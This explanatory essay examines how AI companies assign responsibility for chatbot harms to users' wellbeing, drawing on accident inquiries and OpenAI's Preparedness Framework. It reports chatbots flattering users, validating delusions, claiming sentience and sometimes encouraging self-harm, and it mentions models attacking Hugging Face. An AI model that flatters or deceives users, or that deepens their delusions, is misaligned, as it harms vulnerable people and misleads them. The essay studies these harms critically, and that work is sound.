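# How AI companies divide responsibility for harms to users' wellbeing

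## Which harms are meant and which teams could own them

User wellbeing harm is psychological or social damage that a chatbot does to the person using it, such as worsened suicidal thinking, a reinforced delusion or an unhealthy dependence. The companies that build chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), employ some people to guard against catastrophes and others to catch people who misuse the product. Wellbeing harms can happen without a catastrophe or misuse, so it is not obvious whose job it is to notice them, stop them and answer for them.

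In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto with no history of mental illness, came to believe while talking with ChatGPT that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He talked with it for 300 hours over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The chatbot advised him to warn national security agencies, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Brooks is now suing OpenAI and alleges that the product caused his spiral into delusion and destroyed his reputation, according to Milton (2026) in *Man vs. Machine*. Whatever the court decides, the case illustrates a type of harm in which the user breaks no usage rule,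 since Brooks spent the three weeks talking about mathematics.

Delusions of this sort seem to build through many small agreements. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers had a language model label each message and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. They often rephrased what the user had just written, extended it a little, and added that the thought was unique and had large implications. Few of these replies would alarm a reviewer who saw them one at a time. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so the percentages describe bad cases and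 can't be applied to ordinary use.

### The kinds of harm

Companies have worked longest on conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 its models have been trained to withhold self-harm instructions and steer users toward help. In the same post, the company conceded that this training can degrade as a conversation grows, so a chatbot may offer a hotline at first but many messages later give an answer it should have withheld. Chatbots can also fail by not offering help. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users disclosed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. In October, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which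 chatbots spotted distress well but frequently did not refer the user to help.

Reinforced delusion or mania is harder to detect. A delusion is a fixed belief that survives contrary evidence, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and confidence, often with little sleep. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who says, after two nights awake, that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. It acknowledged that ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. A filter for forbidden requests would miss this conversation because the user hasn't made one.

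In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports that a support group had gathered and judged that 102 described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the belief. Of all 185 reports, 56.8% described social isolation, 33.0% relationship breakdown and 16.8% job loss. Four reports described a death by suicide.

Recent models reinforce delusion and mania less often than older ones. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants, and published the results in August 2026. The newest models reinforced delusion or mania in roughly 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, against 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as hard cases, so these are not rates for ordinary use.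 The wide range among the newest models suggests that much depends on developers' choices. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built on transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, found that contemporary chatbots still show the behaviors characteristic of those spirals.

Emotional reliance is attachment to or dependence on a chatbot that displaces other relationships or harms the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led analysis of conversations with Claude, grades dependence from mild, where a user checks in by habit but functions normally, to severe, where the user cannot get through a day without the chatbot. The milder grades look like commercial success, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied users' emotional wellbeing,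 partly through a month-long trial with 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may use chatbots more, but it means a team cannot tell from usage alone which users are doing well.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, is a behavior that often does no injury. Excessive praise for a mediocre business plan, for example, is mostly a nuisance. Sycophancy belongs on the list because it contributes to the other harms. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic validation was the most common way in which Claude's replies risked distorting a user's picture of reality. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with such risks more often than to the average conversation. Companies train models partly on ratings like these. In April 2025, OpenAI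 withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and its staff traced the flattery to giving such ratings too much weight. The people who tune a model on ratings may never see the harm to a user that appears weeks later.

### How many users show signs of distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column below multiplies each share by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

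| What OpenAI estimated | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent (the message share also counts implicit indicators and suicidal ideation) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

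The arithmetic for the first row is 0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the same numbers. Adding the rows would count some users more than once, because some show more than one kind of sign. The three groups together contain between 1.2 million people, if they overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

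The estimates are uncertain in other ways. OpenAI explained that its detector has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when a condition is rare, those false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that 7 users in every 10,000 are experiencing psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds all 7 but wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the rest. It will flag about 17 users, and counting them all as real cases would put the rate at 0.17% instead of 0.07%. A detector that misses euphemisms, on the other hand, will undercount. OpenAI gave no error rates with its prevalence estimates and warned that the numbers might change materially. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk.

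Measured rates depend as much on definitions as on detectors. One analysis found that 0.21% of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations met a conservative definition of a mental health conversation, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, according to epocrates, a medical information service. Because this is a share of conversations in which people sought help, it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's figures, which are shares of users.

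Newer figures for ChatGPT mostly update the number of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new percentages. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) put them above one billion. At one billion users, 0.07% would be 700,000 people, but there is no particular reason to assume that the percentage stayed the same while the models and the users changed.

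Sharma and colleagues ran automated classifiers over 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, where the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief, for example, or supplied fabricated information. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The similarity between 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations, based on what the chatbot did, and OpenAI's is a share of people, based on the signs they showed.

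None of this shows that chatbots cause psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. Among 800 million people, many would be ill in any given week even without chatbots, and we can't tell from prevalence alone who was already ill before using one. That would require comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or following users over time. Morrin and colleagues are similarly cautious about their 185 reports, which were unverified and came from people who wanted to report harm. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, while 44.9% described what looked like a first one. Onsets clustered in mid-2025, around and after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, though growth in use could also explain this.

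A company can be responsible for its chatbot's replies even if it hasn't determined what caused a user's illness. A user who already has a delusion can come to believe it more firmly during a conversation, and the replies are the part of that conversation the company controls.

### The functions of a large AI company

Eight kinds of team could plausibly own some of this work. The frontier-risk team tests models for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and designs ways to contain them. OpenAI calls this work Preparedness, and it disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded the team in July 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Safety researchers study how models fail more generally, and the company expects them to produce findings, tests and training methods. The model behavior team shapes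 a model's tone, personality and response habits to make the chatbot good to talk to without making it false or cloying.

Product policy staff decide what people may and may not use the product for. Trust and safety staff turn this into usage rules and enforce them, investigate abuse and handle reports about accounts. Both teams normally look for wrongdoers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress. The human review that OpenAI described that August was for users planning to harm others, and the reviewers could ban accounts. A ban is a sensible remedy against a fraudster, but it is much less clear how it would help a man who thinks he has broken the internet with a formula.

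Product and growth staff build features and try to get more people to use and pay for them. OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, and that an internal memo in October set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Both accounts can be true, since how often users return is different from how long they stay, but dependent users raise the return rate just as other returning users do.

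User support answers individual complaints and tries to resolve them quickly. Legal staff limit the company's liability and defend it in court. In its published principles for mental health lawsuits, OpenAI puts establishing the facts first and says it improves its technology "independent of any litigation". Lawyers may therefore learn more about a single case than anyone else at the company but have no part in changing the product.

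### The four parts of ownership

An owner is the person or team that must notice a harm, has the authority and resources to act on it, and answers for the result. A company can easily give the information, authority, resources and accountability to four different people.

A team has information if it knows of the harm while there is still time to act, and authority if it can change a model, add a feature or hold back a release without first persuading another team. OpenAI's safety researchers once had information but lacked authority. Their study of heavy users suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount.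 The colleagues' doubts may have been reasonable, but researchers who have to persuade another team do not get to decide how much evidence is enough.

Resources are the staff, tools and time a team needs to use whatever authority it has. A tiny group at OpenAI assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with the disturbing content, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. More authority would not help such a group much if it still read conversations after the crisis.

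Answerability means that a specific person or team has to explain the outcome and faces some consequence if it is bad. TNW raised this issue about catastrophic risk, saying that regulators, reporters and staff could point to a named team afterwards, but that OpenAI had not named the senior people who would now make the decision. A person who has only answerability will take the blame for other people's choices.

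A hypothetical user of such a company's chatbot talks to it for three weeks about a scientific discovery, sleeps less and less, and stops seeing her friends. The frontier-risk team has tested the model for help with weapons and found no cause for alarm. Safety researchers have circulated a finding that long conversations go worse than short ones. The model behavior team has noted that the latest version flatters users. Product policy staff see no forbidden use, and trust and safety staff see no offender. The product team's dashboard shows her as a daily user. Her brother writes to user support, which replies politely with a crisis line number and closes the ticket on time. The lawyers have not received a claim.

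All of these people have done the work the company asked of them. The researchers know the pattern, support has the brother's letter, and the product team could add a break reminder within days. But nobody is responsible for putting the three together, or for explaining what went wrong if the woman ends up in hospital.

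## What accident research says about divided responsibility

Carmakers, space agencies and oil companies have all faced the same problem as that hypothetical chatbot company. Several employees each knew part of what was going wrong, but nobody put the parts together, and investigators later spent months finding out why. Psychologists and sociologists have studied this failure in laboratories and archives, and they explain fairly well how competent people can watch a harm develop without acting. But most of their evidence comes from emergencies, crashes and explosions, which differ from a chatbot gradually worsening someone's delusion.

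### Why witnesses wait for one another

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others could act too. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, set out to test it after The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese without helping. (The newspaper later admitted that it had greatly exaggerated the number of witnesses.)

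In the experiment, a student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. She believed the other voices were students, but they were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so she could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people she thought were listening and timed how long she took to leave the room and tell someone. The main comparison involved 52 women.

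| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander reports before the seizure ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from the paper, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that each of n bystanders helps. For five bystanders it gives 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84. By the end of the seizure, the four extra witnesses had not improved the victim's chance of getting help, and earlier on they had delayed it. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone bystander would have gone for help about half the time, while nobody in a group of five would have done so.

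The students who stayed in their rooms still cared what happened. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Personality measures barely predicted who would help, and students in the larger groups said the presence of others had not affected them. People seem not to notice this influence on themselves, so a company learns little by asking its staff whether they would speak up.

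The groups were small, and the difference in speed between one bystander and two was not statistically significant. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 7,700 participants, confirmed that people help less when others are present but found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present.

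People in a street can see one another, which may explain much of the difference. Darley and Latané warned that their experiment was unlike a fire, where bystanders watch and talk to each other. A company with separate teams resembles the laboratory more than the street. A support agent who reads a worried letter from a user's brother can't see whether a safety researcher is already looking into the problem, and may reasonably assume that one is. The agent may also not know whom to tell, whereas the students knew that an assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor.

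### Many hands and layered defenses

Diffusion of responsibility affects people while they can still help. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the difficulty of assigning responsibility afterwards, which he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person had contributed, allowing for excuses such as ignorance and compulsion, rather than blame whoever is at the top or everyone collectively.

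Nearly everyone at the hypothetical chatbot company could truthfully give those excuses. Support staff did not know about the pattern, and the researchers who knew about it could not change the product. Naming an owner in advance removes most of these excuses.

Most organizations rely on several checks, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The psychologist James Reason compared these defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people on the front line. Others are what Reason called latent failures, such as poor management decisions or a flawed design, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a review of accident models. Latent failures can go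 unnoticed for years until a front-line mistake exposes them.

How well layered checks protect users depends heavily on whether their failures are unrelated. Suppose a company has four checks that each miss one harmful case in ten. If the misses are independent, only one case in 10,000 gets past all four. But if all four checks look for people who break the rules, they will all miss a user who is harmed without breaking a rule, and so will a fifth check of the same kind. A company can therefore have many safety teams and still have no defense against a harm that no team is assigned to look for.

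### General Motors and the word "convenience"

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million small cars, mostly Chevrolet Cobalts and similar models, because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the steering and brakes lost power assistance, and the airbags stopped working, as The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* explains. The problem had gone uncorrected for 11 years.

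GM's board asked Valukas, a former US Attorney, to find out why. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) drew on more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

Much of the answer is that GM's staff classified stalling as a matter of "customer convenience". Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* recounts that they therefore gave it far less attention than they would have given a safety problem. They did not understand that a car that shut down while moving would also lose its airbags. Someone who thinks only about engines can mistake a stall for an inconvenience, because recognizing it as a safety defect requires knowing what the airbag engineers know.

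Valukas described a GM review committee whose members came from across the vehicle's systems so that they could recognize when a problem in one part affected another. Their range of expertise evidently did not ensure that anyone asked the right question. *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, quotes him as writing that the switch had gone through an "astonishing number of committees" and that he could not tell who had decided anything. One witness told his team about the "GM salute", in which an employee crosses his arms and points outward at other people to show that the responsibility is theirs.

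In 2007 an outside crash investigator named Young concluded that a Cobalt's ignition had slipped before a crash and disabled the airbags. He had found stalling complaints to regulators and a bulletin about the switch that GM had sent to dealers. GM had an electronic copy of his report that year, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Also in 2007, an engineer who worked with GM's liability defense team began tracking airbag failures in Cobalts and noticed a pattern. GM's lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages, Insurance Journal (2014) reported. The people defending GM against claims had some of the best information about the defect, but fixing cars was not their job.

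GM dismissed 15 employees. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said the inquiry had found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. If that is right, the misclassification was an honest mistake, and it was enough to lead to deaths. GM linked at least 13 deaths to the switch at the time, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

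The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed this account and called Valukas's report a corporate defense against criminal charges. Valukas chaired a law firm that was GM's outside counsel, and the group accused him of leaving out documents that showed GM's top management treating stalling as a safety defect. Carmakers had already carried out over 300 safety recalls for stalling, according to the group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. On this view, the label was less innocent, since people in the industry knew that a stalled car could kill. The disagreement matters for judging GM's motives, but the lesson for someone designing a company is much the same either way, because a label that lowers a problem's priority misleads people who would otherwise deal with it and helps others avoid it.

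### How NASA got used to falling foam

GM seems to have misjudged its defect from early on, whereas NASA engineers recognized a danger at first and then gradually stopped seeing it as one.

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through rubber O-ring seals in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the decision to launch as a likely case of misconduct, but found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Earlier shuttles had come back with damaged seals. Each time engineers made a repair, the next shuttle returned safely, and the damage came to seem acceptable, a process Vaughan called the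 normalization of deviance.

The process is hard to resist because every step looks reasonable. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that after a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur, and others happened so often that the shuttle seemed to be behaving as predicted.

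In 2003, seventeen years after the Challenger accident, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam, and NASA's original design rules did not allow the foam to shed debris that could endanger the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to tolerate violations of that rule. Debris did so much damage on the first flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. But shuttles hit by foam kept landing safely, and staff began to treat the damage as a repair job between flights. In 1992, one office closed a case of foam loss as an "accepted risk", while another closed the same case as not a safety issue.

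In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off and hit one of the shuttle's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording it as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required a named part of NASA to resolve the problem, or show it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers instead recorded it as an "action", with a deadline that slipped until after two more launches. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area. The board found that foam had come off there on about one in ten of the flights with usable pictures.

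The second of those two launches was Columbia's. NASA's history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the board's use of her concept is not independent support for it. But the changing labels appear in NASA's own documents.

### The request for pictures of Columbia

Foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff on January 16, 2003. Photo analysts spotted the strike the next day, when the crew had two weeks left in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed what followed, which is probably the best-documented case of a warning that reached many people and had no effect.

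Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing, and three requests went out by different routes. On the second day of the flight, the head of the photo group asked a launch manager in person. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager telephoned the head of shuttle systems integration. That day Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, also emailed his engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. His team had gone through its own department because the mission's managers had taken little part in its work. Because the request came by that route, the mission's managers saw it as something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed.

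On the seventh day a launch manager asked the Defense Department to start planning for the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then tried to find out who had a "requirement" for them. The managers she asked said they had none, but she did not ask the team analyzing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes, and Rocha's colleagues took this as a final refusal. Two safety officials, one of them the most senior at NASA, heard about the idea that day and did nothing to obtain pictures. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

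The board counted eight missed opportunities. It also pointed out that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by making engineers show that the flight was unsafe, rather than that it was safe, without the pictures that might have let them do so. Ham reportedly said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage, but nobody had studied whether that was true. The board later worked out a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew.

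Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's structure can keep people from seeing how serious a problem is, even when they know it exists and no one is hiding anything. NASA's safety staff knew about the foam, but they relied on the shuttle program for their analysis, funding and authority. A safety team at a chatbot company would be in a similar position if everything it knew about users came from the product team's dashboard.

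The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main organizational remedy was an independent technical authority. Until then, the shuttle program had controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety requirements and any exceptions to them. The board recommended a separate body that would decide what counted as an anomaly, have sole power to grant exceptions to technical standards, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund this body, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board cited the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which separates technical authority from program management in a similar way and had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy's program also differed from NASA's in its training, its technology and its immunity from some budget pressures, so its record is suggestive but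 can't show how much the separation itself contributed.

NASA had received similar advice before. The commission on the Challenger accident recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the individual space centers still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Vaughan recounts that budget cuts then shrank the safety workforce, while each successful flight made the cuts look reasonable. After Columbia, NASA hurriedly designed a new safety center before the board had published its recommendation, then found that the center did not match what the board recommended.

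### The injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. An independent panel chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker reviewed safety at BP's five US refineries. It reported in January 2007 that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

Process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control, is easily confused with ordinary workplace safety. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a review of accidents and project failures, distinguishes accidents in complex systems from occupational accidents such as falls from ladders. Handrails reduce falls but don't stop pressure from building up in a refinery tower. Because minor injuries are far more common than explosions, a refinery's injury rate can improve for years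 while the danger of an explosion grows.

The Baker panel's findings help explain how executives could sincerely believe that their refineries were getting safer. The injury rate was convincing because it measured something real and worth reducing. But the panel was not investigating the cause of the explosion, so its findings do not prove that the misleading injury rate led to those deaths.

A chatbot company could make the same mistake with a good test of whether its model refuses to give instructions for self-harm. The refusal rate might rise from one release to the next while the model became more likely to tell sleepless users that they had made a historic discovery, and the safety report could look excellent without anyone falsifying anything.

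### How far the lessons carry over

Hindsight is the most obvious reason to be careful with all three inquiries. Investigators know which warning mattered, but the engineers at the time saw it among hundreds that didn't. Inquiries also follow disasters, and nobody spends months examining a company whose committees were just as confusing but whose cars happened not to crash, so we don't know how often such arrangements do no harm. Vaughan similarly notes that the loss of Columbia obscured any mistakes that NASA's reforms after Challenger had prevented. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also warns that investigators find what their theory of accidents leads them to look for.

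This objection doesn't undermine the evidence that dates from before the outcome. During the flight, Ham wrote in an email that the earlier reasoning for flying after foam loss "was lousy then and still is". Rocha asked for pictures while there was still time to take them. Outsiders can't fairly expect a company to recognize every weak signal, but they can ask how it responded to written warnings from its own staff.

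The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly linked that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. He also argued that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted part of this and warned NASA against blind faith in redundant warning systems. But it thought an agency that regarded accidents as inevitable might tolerate risks it could prevent.

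Perrow's argument seems to apply only partly to chatbots. Nobody can foresee everything a model will say to hundreds of millions of people, so some harmful replies are probably unavoidable. But the events are not tightly linked in his sense. Allan Brooks's conversations about his formula lasted 21 days, which left plenty of time to interrupt them. Perrow's warning about added safeguards is more useful here. Five teams that each receive a copy of every complaint may handle them worse than one team would, for the reason Darley and Latané found.

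The largest difference between a single physical accident and harm to a chatbot user is that the user's harm is spread over many conversations. Foam hit Columbia at a known moment, which was filmed, and a photograph of the wing might have shown whether it was damaged. A user's growing delusion has no such moment and leaves no wreckage to examine, and the user may deny that anything is wrong. Since it is often unclear what the chatbot caused, a company's staff can honestly disagree about whether there is anything to fix.

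This weakens the comparison with the last minutes of an accident more than the comparison with the years before it. GM also learned of its defect through scattered complaints from people who did not know one another, and any one of the stalls might have had an innocent explanation. NASA had two decades of ambiguous foam strikes. GM is probably the closest of the three cases to a chatbot company, because its customers were harmed one at a time and out of its sight. The main difference is that GM's engineers could eventually take a switch apart and measure it. Whoever is responsible for wellbeing harms at an AI company will more often have to act on uncertain evidence, and needs the authority to do so without first convincing every doubter.

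### Four questions to ask of any company

The inquiries suggest four questions that a regulator, a board member or a new head of safety could ask. The questions are most useful when asked about a particular incident, since almost any company can give good answers about its principles.

1. How did the company classify the harm? Ask for the label that staff used at the time and what that label obliged anyone to do. "Customer convenience" at GM and "action" at NASA both meant that work could continue. At a chatbot company, a complaint about a user's delusion might go down as a matter of tone or user satisfaction. It is also worth asking who could have changed the label and whether anyone tried.

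2. Who could stop the work? The answer should be a person or a small group, with the power to hold back a release or withdraw a feature without the agreement of those who want to ship it. If that person's budget comes from the product team, the power may exist only on paper, as it did for NASA's safety staff. A record of having used it at least once is better evidence than an organization chart.

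3. Where did warnings go? Choose one real warning, such as a letter from a user's family, and follow it from the day it arrived. Find out who read it, what they could do about it, and whether the sender ever got a decision with reasons. GM received Young's report, and Rocha's managers received his email, so proof that a warning arrived is not enough.

4. Which metric stood in for safety? Look at the figures that executives see regularly and ask whether each could improve while users were getting worse. BP's injury rate could. So could a chatbot's refusal rate, the number of accounts banned, or the share of support tickets closed on time.

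## Deciding whether a wellbeing harm counts as a safety risk

Staff at an AI company classify harms largely according to written policies, which list the dangers the company tests for before a release and the people who must judge the results. Staff have to deal with a listed harm before launch. The policy doesn't require them to deal with an unlisted one, so they can set it aside as easily as GM's engineers set aside a "customer convenience" problem.

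OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for catastrophic risks and have a usage policy that tells customers what they must not do with the product. Neither usually covers a chatbot that reinforces a delusion. The chatbot harms one user at a time, which is too small in scale for the risk framework, and the user has not broken the usage policy.

### The five criteria in OpenAI's framework

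OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three AI capabilities, which the company calls tracked categories: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. For each one, staff work out how the capability could lead to severe harm and set thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. They test every new frontier model against the thresholds and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

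Few harms qualify for this treatment. OpenAI calls a harm severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
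- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale in the definition.
- **Net new:** people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it.

Reinforced delusion meets these criteria better than one might expect. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied show a fairly clear path to injury. The harm is also arguably net new. People have always had delusions, but in 2021 Allan Brooks could hardly have found a companion willing to discuss his formula for 300 hours at almost no cost.

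Whether the harm is severe depends on whether injuries to separate users are counted together. OpenAI's estimate implied that about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT gravely worsened the condition of one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,600 people, enough to count as the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which does not require the injuries to happen together. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it could be far lower.

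The last criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is the hardest to meet. A delusion builds over days or weeks, and a company can interrupt it, so it is neither, although a resulting death is irremediable. The criterion makes sense for an engineered virus, which nobody can recall after its release. Applied to users' wellbeing, it oddly excludes harms because there would be time to stop them.

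Even if OpenAI lowered its bar for severity, it could not simply add a fourth category for wellbeing and run its usual kind of test. That test measures what a model can do when someone pushes it as hard as possible, using a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Wellbeing harm depends on what the ordinary product tends to do in normal use. Any capable model can flatter a sleepless user, and Transluce found that the newest models reinforce delusions less often than older ones, so a capability threshold could flag the safer models.

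The focus on capability also affects which releases OpenAI examines. A model fine-tuned from one below the thresholds usually needs no additional safeguards unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. In April 2025, the same month it published the framework, OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update that flattered users. That update presumably didn't make the model better at designing weapons, so the Safety Advisory Group would have had no reason under the framework to look at it.

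OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was doing so because its models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and because a forthcoming model called Astra showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. Users' wellbeing was not among the reasons. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again concentrated on misuse and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions).

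### Where persuasion went

Before April 2025, OpenAI also tracked persuasion, which was probably the category closest to what happened to Brooks. It dropped the category, saying the risks did not fit the framework's criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, treated this as a decision about mass manipulation and disinformation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

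OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations into misuse, such as covert influence operations. Of these, only the Model Spec governs how a chatbot treats the customer, since the other two are aimed at customers who use a chatbot to influence other people.

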